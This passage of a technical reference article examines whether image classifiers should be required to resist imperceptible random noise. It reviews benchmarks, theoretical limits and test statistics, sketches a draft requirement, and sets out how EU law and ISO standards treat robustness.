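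The scores are also hard to compare with clean accuracy. The paper follows the PRBench procedure, which counts only images that the network first gets right, but its own definition of the score doesn't include this restriction. If the ResNet-18's score of 66.03% for defocus blur covers all test images, blur lowered its accuracy by about 25 points. If the score covers only the images it first got right, the network was right both with and without blur on 59.9% of all test images. Blur then lowered its accuracy by up to about 31 points, depending on how many images it got right only with blur.

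Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that a probability is more useful in medicine than a worst case, but the probability depends on how often each corruption occurs and how strong it is. Their scores describe what happens once an image is blurred or discoloured. To estimate the risk to patients, a hospital would also need to know how many of its images are damaged this way.

### Phones and video frames

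Ordinary photographs avoid the question of whether artificial noise is realistic. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built two datasets containing 57,897 video frames in 3,139 sets of similar pictures. Human experts checked that the pictures in each set were similar. The accuracy of classifiers trained on ImageNet fell by a median of 16 percentage points on one dataset and 10 points on the other.

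These losses are much larger than those faint noise causes on CIFAR-10. But each set averages about 18 frames, which gives a classifier many chances to fail, so the figures may not apply to a single pair of frames. The experts also judged whether the frames were similar, a looser standard than being unable to tell them apart. Like the two fox frames of Zheng and colleagues, the pictures can differ through movement, focus and video compression, none of which is independent noise in each pixel.

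*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) tested one compact network, MobileNetV2, on photographs of the same objects taken by five phones. The phones were mounted in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains, and they photographed each object on the screen at five angles. In one example, the network recognised a backpack in the photograph from a Galaxy S10 but classified it as a pillow in the one from an iPhone XR.

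The curtains and the fixed mount removed most differences in lighting and position. The remaining differences came largely from the phones' lenses, sensors and software, which affect all of a phone's photographs systematically. These differences were therefore mostly not random, and they could be visible to a person.

### Decoding, resizing and small shifts

A classifier can also receive different pixel values from the same image file. A JPEG file stores a picture as a set of wave patterns, which a decoder turns back into pixels. According to *SysNoise* (2023), common programs such as OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg produce slightly different colours from the same file, because some use a faster, less exact calculation. Accuracy drops when a developer trains a network with one decoder and uses it with another. Differences in resizing and colour conversion can have a similar effect.

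An earlier project, *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), tested differences in decoding and resizing separately. It compared three decoders with the resizing method fixed, then six resizing methods with the decoder fixed.

Small differences between decoders are probably the best example here of changes that people cannot see, although neither project appears to rely on a viewing test. A decoder normally gives the same pixels every time it opens the same file, so these differences are not random and are easier to prevent than noise. A developer can use the same decoder and resizing method in training and in use.

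Newer studies have found that vision-language models are sensitive to small structured changes too. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often fail when an image is shifted by only a few pixels. Both models are now several generations old. A model was also much more likely to be correct on questions where its answer stayed the same.

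Wani and colleagues found that rescaling the pictures changed 7.9% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers but hardly affected its accuracy. Of 3,493 answers, 95 went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right, so a net score like iCE would have shown a slight improvement. Larger models were not reliably more stable. Gemma-3-12B was more accurate than Gemma-3-4B, but at least one of the changes they tried altered its answer for 67% of the pictures, compared with 47% for the smaller model. Those changes included plainly visible ones, such as writing over the picture.

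*VLM-RobustBench* allows a direct comparison between noise and structured changes. The weakest glass blur, which distorts small neighbouring areas, lowered accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 points, while the weakest Gaussian noise did not lower it. Light JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 80, lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points for two of the four model families. Sensitivity to one kind of slight change is therefore no evidence of sensitivity to another, so failures after shifts or resizing cannot confirm the iCE result.

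*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) describes a possible way to keep a model's answers stable when a picture's exposure, blur or JPEG compression changes. The researchers compare the model's internal activity on original pictures and on altered copies that change its answer. They use the differences to estimate which directions in that activity lead to changed answers, then weaken those directions when the model seems close to changing its answer. The method must be calibrated separately for each model, dataset and type of change. It also aims to restore the model's original answer, which may have been wrong.

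### Repeated photographs of the same scene

The closest natural equivalent of random noise is a series of photographs taken with one fixed camera under constant light, because most of the difference between two such photographs should come from chance variation in the sensor. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a collection of this kind, ImageNet-ES. Researchers displayed 2,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures on a screen and, using automatic exposure, photographed each one five times with the room lights on and five times with them off, for a total of 20,000 photographs. They also took many more with manual settings.

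*Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a second collection, which uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting and again has five automatic shots of each scene. Researchers built both collections mainly to study large differences in light and camera settings. But counting how often a classifier gives different answers for the five automatic shots of the same scene would also test the weakness without artificial noise.

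The camera's automatic settings could still interfere. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) notes that automatic shots in the collection of printed pictures often look dark in the part given to the classifier. The camera may have set the exposure for a different part of the scene. A change of exposure between the five shots would spoil a comparison of them, though an error that affects all five equally would not. Anyone using the photographs this way would need to compare the recorded camera settings first, and then check whether people can tell the shots apart.

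## Should resistance to imperceptible noise be a minimum requirement?

Siedel and colleagues recommend further developing the set of imperceptible corruptions "as a minimum requirement for the robustness of vision models" and evaluating measures such as iCE for this purpose. This is a proposal for research, since it has no pass mark and leaves open which noise to use. They also call iCE a minimum requirement, but it can't be one until someone sets a limit for it.

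Siedel and colleagues made this proposal with workplace safety in mind. Three of the four work at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. In their 2022 paper, they explain that European law requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their machines, and that risk combines the probability of a hazardous event with its severity. A manufacturer whose machine relies on an image classifier therefore needs to know how often the classifier fails, which tests with random corruptions can help to estimate. The researchers leave out deliberate attacks, which they consider mainly a security concern.

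### The case for a requirement

A classifier is hard to defend if it gives different labels to two pictures that people cannot tell apart. Unlike fog or blur, invisible noise cannot hide the object, so there is little room to argue about how much of it a classifier should tolerate.

The test also takes little computation, since computing iCE on CIFAR-10 requires only 70,000 classifications. Testers do not have to search for harmful changes or look inside the network, so an outside laboratory could test a finished product. Counting changed answers doesn't require labels, so a manufacturer could use unlabelled pictures from the camera the product will use.

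Developers could also meet a limit on iCE with existing methods. In experiments by Siedel and colleagues, training with noise added almost no computing time, although it usually raised the error on clean images.

### Every classifier has a boundary

Any classifier that uses more than one class has a decision boundary, so none can be stable on every possible picture. Dai and Gifford (2021) proved a much stronger result in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*.

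They consider all possible pictures of $n$ by $n$ pixels, with $h$ colour values per pixel and $b$ bits per value. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one of these pictures but no more than half of them. Take any interesting class, any classifier and any number $c$ above zero. The share of the class's pictures that keep their label under every L2 change of up to

$$c + \frac{2n\sqrt{h}}{2^b}$$

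is less than $2e^{-c^2/2}$. The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional spaces, in which nearly all of a region lies close to its edge.

For a CIFAR picture, $n$ is 32, $h$ is 3 and $b$ is 8, so the second term is 0.43. Setting $c$ to 3.26 makes the share 1%. Therefore, for any classifier, more than 99% of the pictures in an interesting class have a differently labelled picture within an L2 distance of about 3.7.

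This is no reason to reject a requirement that classifiers resist faint random noise. For CIFAR-sized images, the theorem gives no information about L2 changes below about 1.6, which is three times the length of the L2 noise in iCE. It covers fainter changes in larger images. At 224 by 224 pixels, it starts to apply at an L2 distance of about 4.2, or a typical change of 2.8 grey levels. But even there, it concerns the most harmful possible change, which a random corruption is very unlikely to be.

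One of Dai and Gifford's examples shows the difference. Their classifier adds up all the values in a picture and picks one of two classes, depending on whether the total is above or below half the maximum. The figures here are this reference's own calculations for CIFAR-sized pictures of pure static, whose totals have a standard deviation of 16. An attacker who may shift each value by 0.01 can move the total by about 31, enough to change the class of about 95% of the pictures. Random L-infinity noise with the same limit typically moves the total by 0.32 and changes the class of about 0.6%.

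The theorem also counts all possible pictures equally, and almost all of them look like static. Only a tiny fraction are photographs, and a classifier could in principle keep its decision boundary away from most photographs.

The result also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who labels pictures on a monitor, with a memory that ensures repeated pictures get the same label. This arrangement is a classifier, so some small changes must alter its answers too. For example, a few thin lines can add a parachute to a photograph. Dai and Gifford conclude that a vision system in line with human sight should not resist every small change, because people don't. A requirement should therefore cover changes that people cannot see, rather than all changes within some p-norm distance, and it should tolerate a small number of changed answers.

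### Ambiguous pictures

The pictures that change class under faint noise may be ones that people also find hard to classify. If a photograph could show either a cat or a dog, a classifier is arguably right to place it near the boundary between the two classes.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained a network on 66 million pictures of computer-drawn curves to decide whether each curve crosses itself. Because a program drew the curves, they could estimate how far each one was from actually gaining or losing a crossing. The network classified 98.75% of new pictures correctly. About 6% of all test pictures were very close to the true boundary between the classes, compared with 53% of the pictures the network got wrong. Many of its ordinary mistakes were therefore on pictures that a person would also find difficult.

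The network made different mistakes under attack. Kindermans and Staats searched for harmful changes with an L2 length of 0.15, which are very hard to spot. Accuracy fell to 12.86%, and the new mistakes included many curves with an obvious crossing. They then trained a network with Gaussian noise whose L2 length was about 32 times that of the attack. This network was 92.84% accurate under the same attack, and its remaining mistakes were mostly on difficult curves.

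If this carries over to photographs, noise training reduces the number of changed answers, and those that remain are mainly excusable. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiment used attacks found by search and an unusually large supply of clean training data. Kindermans and Staats note that noise training gave much weaker protection against attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they do not expect their result to hold at ever higher resolutions. When they doubled the width and height of the pictures and the length of the attack, accuracy fell to 88.52%.

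When a picture is ambiguous, a wrong answer is easier to excuse than an answer that changes after imperceptible noise is added, since a person who is unsure about the picture is equally unsure about its noisy copy. A classifier that must always choose one class cannot express that uncertainty. A fair test could let it decline to answer, or could report changed answers separately for pictures on which several people agree. Nobody appears to have checked how many of the pictures affected by the iCE noise are ambiguous.

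### Ways to pass without being a good classifier

A limit on iCE would favour inaccurate classifiers, because calculating the score involves dividing by the error rate on clean images. Limiting the share of all answers that change avoids this problem and also counts changes that cancel out in the error rate.

Any limit on how often noise may change a classifier's answers needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy. A program that answers "cat" for every picture never changes its answer, but it is right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. Less extreme cases occur in practice. Some networks trained with noise have a near-zero iCE but make more mistakes under faint noise than networks trained without noise.

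Developers could also train on the same noise that the test uses. Hendrycks and Dietterich forbid this for ImageNet-C, but it matters less here if the aim is only that faint noise should not change answers. A network that has learned to ignore faint noise meets that aim, provided that the test uses new pictures and freshly drawn noise.

Passing such a test does not show that a classifier is robust in general. In experiments by Siedel and colleagues, protection carried over between most kinds of random noise, but only training on L0 noise, which sets a few values to their extremes, protected networks well against L0 noise. A classifier could therefore pass a test with noise spread over the whole picture and still fail when a few elements of a camera's sensor are defective.

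### Blur, weather and attackers

Passing the test is even weaker evidence that a network can handle other dangers. A network trained on noise can still have 0% accuracy under adversarial attack, and noise training made some networks that used strong data augmentation worse at handling blur and weather.

These points are compatible with a minimum requirement, since a minimum is only one condition among several. But testing takes effort, and other kinds of image damage may deserve more of it than faint noise. On CIFAR-10, faint noise raised the standard DenseNet's error by 0.92 percentage points on average, while the 15 visible corruptions other than noise raised it by 15.4 points, from 5.37% to 20.72%. Faint noise in every picture would therefore cause about as many extra mistakes as those visible corruptions would in 6% of pictures. A manufacturer whose cameras often face rain or movement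 should probably deal with those first.

Siedel and colleagues (2025) consider it important to preserve accuracy while improving robustness, because nobody can be certain how often corruptions occur in real use.

### An example of a testable requirement

The following draft is our own illustration for a classifier of small images like those in CIFAR-10. Its numbers are examples rather than recommendations.

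| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, drawn separately for each value; results rounded to whole levels from 0 to 255 |
| Evidence that people cannot see it | In 1,000 side-by-side trials, viewers pick out the noisy picture at most 523 times |
| Limit on changed answers | Less than 1% of pictures, with 95% confidence |
| Minimum accuracy | 94% on the clean pictures |
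| Sample | 10,000 new pictures with one noisy copy each, and at most 83 changed answers |

The noise is about as strong as the CIFAR noise in iCE. One noise distribution should be enough to test a classifier whose boundaries are nearly flat, although a second test that strongly alters a few values would catch the weakness to L0 noise.

In the viewing test, 523 correct choices out of 1,000 would mean, with 95% confidence, that viewers see the noise in at most about 10% of pictures. That 10% could include every picture for which the classifier's answer changed, so viewers should also compare the two versions of each picture whose answer changed. A classifier that passed would have at most 83 such pictures.

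The limit applies to any change of answer, whether or not the first answer was right. Siedel and colleagues (2022) note that robustness in the strict sense includes all such changes, but that a change may not be a failure if the classifier was already wrong. A manufacturer who cares only about new mistakes could count those separately, but would need labels to do so.

Published results can show that some networks would fail this draft requirement, but not that any would pass. The standard DenseNet made 92 more mistakes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures with faint noise than without it, so at least 92 answers changed. If the draft noise has the same effect, the network fails. The network trained with RandAugment made about 87 more mistakes and would fail too. The AugMix network made about 22 more, but the noise could also have changed many other answers, with corrected mistakes offsetting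 new ones, so it might pass or fail.

A limit of 1% is also far too loose for some uses. Suppose a camera checks ten times a second whether a hand is near a blade. If noise changed 1% of the answers, it would change one every ten seconds on average. The right limit depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do and whether the machine acts on a single picture.

### How many pictures a test needs

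Suppose noise changes the answer for a share $p$ of all pictures. The chance of testing $n$ independent pictures without seeing a single change is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no answers change in 300 pictures, the true rate of changed answers is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 pictures without a change, and showing that it is below one in a million takes three million. A camera recording ten pictures a second would collect three million in about three and a half days, but consecutive frames are too similar to count as independent.

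A small test that allows no changes would reject many good classifiers. Passing any of the three tests in the table establishes a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The last column shows how often a classifier with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass each test.

| Pictures | Changed answers allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 57% |
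| 10,000 | 83 | almost 100% |

Allowing some changes also avoids a difficulty with the human-based requirements of Hu and colleagues, who asked for 95% confidence that a classifier loses nothing.

Extra noisy copies cannot replace extra pictures, because most changes in the classifier's answer occur on the few pictures near its decision boundary. A test with 100 copies of each of 100 pictures therefore gives much less information than one with 10,000 different pictures. The pictures should also come from the setting where the classifier will be used, because a result for photographs of frogs and trucks has little bearing on a factory camera.

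Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. A classifier whose true rate is at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a manufacturer tests ten such versions on separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is up to 40%. A requirement should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the manufacturer report all of them.

### What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act already requires robustness, but only of systems it classifies as high-risk. These must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings (European Commission, *Article 15*). Noise from a camera sensor could plausibly fall under this wording, although the article does not mention it. The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

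This text, which predates a July 2026 amendment to the act, sets no numerical limit for random noise or anything else. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods to address the technical side. Manufacturers must state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't require them to state its robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

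Article 15 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

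The same regulation largely exempts machinery, the field that Siedel and colleagues have in mind, from the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add matching health and safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*). Manufacturers will not have a period in which they can choose between the two, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess. One covers safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether that includes an image classifier that stops learning before it goes on sale.

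The Machinery Regulation does not appear to set a numerical limit for image noise either. The AI Act's robustness rule, which the regulation is due to adopt, contains no such limit.

The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The first part, a technical report (ISO, 2021), surveys existing methods and includes a chapter on statistical ones. The second part (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which aim to prove that a network is robust.

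The third part is the most relevant to random noise because it covers statistical methods, including, by ISO's description, how to select, apply and manage them. ISO (2025) circulated it as a draft, and voting closed on 28 April 2026, according to the ISO project record. None of these descriptions of the series includes a limit that a network must meet, so a manufacturer who followed it would probably still have to choose the noise and the acceptable failure rate.

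The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to state how loud a machine is at the operator's position if the level exceeds 70 decibels. They must also give the uncertainty of the figure and describe how they measured it and how the machine was running at the time. A similar rule for image classifiers could require manufacturers to state what share of answers changes when a specified faint noise is added, with the uncertainty and the type of pictures tested. Buyers could then compare products before anyone agreed on a pass mark.
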